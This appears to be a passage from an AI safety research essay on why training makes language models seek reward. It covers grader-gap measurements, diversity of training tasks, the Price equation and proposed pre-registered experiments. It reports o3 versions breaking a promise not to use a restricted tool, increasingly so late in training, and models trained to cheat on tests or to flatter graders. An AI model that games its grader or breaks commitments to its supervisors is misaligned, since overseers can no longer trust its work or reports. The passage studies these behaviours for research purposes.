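The contrast matters because a single claim would prove little. A model that has read many documents about one style might use it more because the style has become familiar, or because the model infers that users like that style too.

To compare the results with CoinRun, suppose the model's behaviour is a blend that gives weight a to the grader and 1 − a to the other party. The two rates are then a and 1 − a, so the gap between them is 2a − 1. The degree-profile favours an even blend, where a = 1/2 and the gap is zero.

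| Model | Behaviour | Grader gap, in percentage points | Implied weight on the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early in training | Breaking a promise to finish a task | 40 − 24 = 16 | 0.58 |
| o3, late in training | Breaking a promise to finish a task | 87 − 9 = 78 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | Programming style | 33 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat on tests | Programming style | 86 | 0.93 |

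In the first two rows, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The other party was OpenAI's leadership, which, according to the documents, wanted honesty, while the grader favored completed tasks. The o3 versions came from a capabilities training run, before any safety training.

As with promises, the average grader gap for three matters of programming style rose during the run, across 14 coding tests. When the documents put users, developers and a fictional EU regulation in conflict, without a grader, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little. The rise therefore seems specific to graders, although it was stronger in some tests than in others.

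To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to flatter a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had learned to flatter. A complication in the promise experiment is that both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. This affects the gap between the two copies less than it affects either copy's rate alone.

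The minimum-degree bias does not explain the trend. If the grader and developer agree in every episode, training on more episodes does not break the tie between them, and the degree-profile still favours an even blend of the two. Something about the training process must favour the grader.

### Strategies that work in many environments

One candidate is the variety of the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that breaks down the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

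Suppose training consists of 1,000 successful episodes. If they all come from one environment, training can reinforce a trick that works only there 1,000 times, and it can reinforce a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, just as often. If the episodes are split evenly across 100 environments, training can still reinforce the general strategy 1,000 times, but each local trick only ten times.

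*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The required diversity plotted against the initial probability of reward-seeking is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

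This is another instance of the context-bit prediction that a rule that works everywhere beats a collection of rules that each work in one context. It also shows why varied training can help in one case and hurt in another. Variety favours general strategies, and in CoinRun the general strategy was to get the coin. But when a grader scores every task, honest effort and reward-seeking are both general strategies, so variety alone does not favour one over the other.

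Selection can be measured without any notion of simplicity. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does so with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/(average w) + transmission.

Here z is how strongly an individual shows the trait, w is the individual's success, and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. The transmission term covers changes in the trait between a parent and its copies. For a language model, the individuals are its answers. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. Three begin by restating the problem, and only two of those three are correct. The fourth is wrong. If only correct answers were rewarded and the next round copied answers in proportion to their reward, every answer would restate the problem. The equation gives the same rise, from 75%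 to 100%, whether or not restating the problem helped.

The experiment trained a model on school maths problems with automatically checked answers. The traits were features of the model's internal activity. The researchers measured them at the twelfth layer and trained only the later layers, so a given text always received the same feature scores and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 training steps, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common. The size and path of the change differed between features.

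That is a prediction from a measurement made beforehand, but it only covers traits that differ in their covariance with reward. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every training episode have the same covariance with reward, so the selection term cannot separate them.

The evidence that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is also mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by an independent researcher, repeated the contrastive method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One model is a small sample, and its training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect. But the result rules out the simplest version of the claim, that any such training makes any model a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular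 set of inputs, so a model might attend to graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

### What simplicity has not explained

Nobody has shown that polynomial degree over raw tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, describes how these models generalise. Deciding from the tokens whether a question is medical takes a complicated function of many of them, so the rule "give bad advice only about medicine" would have a very high degree. In the context-bit model the rule has degree 1, because we gave the learner a variable for the subject. A language model has something like that variable too, but it comes from pretraining, the earlier training on large amounts of text.

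Pretraining also determines which other variables are available. If a model has a feature for malicious characters, "be malicious" is a small change. Without such a feature, the same behaviour might need separate changes for code, medicine and politics, and fine-tuning on code might affect only the model's code. So we have to know the features before we can use degree to predict anything. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that the terms researchers now use for the behaviour of language models are probably not the right ones, and that better terms might correspond more closely to how training works. If he is right, "harmful" and "seeks reward" may be poor variables for measuring simplicity.

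Appeals to simplicity also risk explaining results too easily, because an account of simplicity that fits either outcome could not have been used to predict which would occur. After Betley and colleagues' experiment, it was natural to say that "be malicious" is simpler than "write insecure code but otherwise behave well". Had the model stayed harmless outside coding, it would have been just as natural to say that changing one skill is simpler than changing a whole character. Researchers surveyed before they saw the result did not predict it.

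### Predictions to make before training

Some predictions, such as the formula for prompts, are definite enough to be proven wrong. Researchers could measure how often a model shows a behaviour with and without each of fifty prompts, calculate r0 + (t − r1) for each, and publish the figures before fine-tuning. If the rate of the behaviour without the prompt after fine-tuning bore no relation to these figures, that would be strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes the lowest-degree change.

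A more precise test would train the model on bad medical advice and good advice on j other subjects, all in equal detail. Each subject has its own variable, which is +1 if the question is about that subject and −1 otherwise. An output of +1 means bad advice and −1 means good advice. If cooking is the only other subject (j = 1), the minimum-degree interpolator is (m − k)/2, where m is the variable for medicine and k is the one for cooking. On a question about cars, both variables are −1, so the output is 0, halfway between good and bad advice. For any j, the same calculation gives a bad-advice rate of 1/(1 + j) on a new subject.

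| Other subjects with good advice | Predicted rate of bad advice on a new subject |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |

If the model has a single variable for "medical or not", one contrasting subject should bring the rate to zero. The experiment could show which encoding better describes the model. If the rate instead depended mainly on how similar the new subject was to medicine, neither encoding would be right, and a measurement like the one Zhang and colleagues made before fine-tuning would be the better guide.

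The claim that good and bad behaviour spread equally far can also be tested. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of one model, each on the same number of cooking examples, with one set showing unusual honesty, one careless advice and one rhyming verse. Degree predicts that all three will spread equally far. Large differences would mean that associations from pretraining matter more than degree. Careless advice might spread further than rhyme, for example, because people who give careless advice about food may be careless about other things, but poets are not expected to rhyme in everything they write.

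Brown and Young predicted the preferences of two-goal agents from those of one-goal agents. For learned objectives, researchers could make similar predictions about graders. Apollo Research predicts that the grader gap grows with the variety of training tasks. The rise in o3's gap does not test this because it came with more training. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with equally accurate graders, and measure each copy's grader gap. If the gap stayed the same, variety would not explain why the later versions of o3 sided with their grader.
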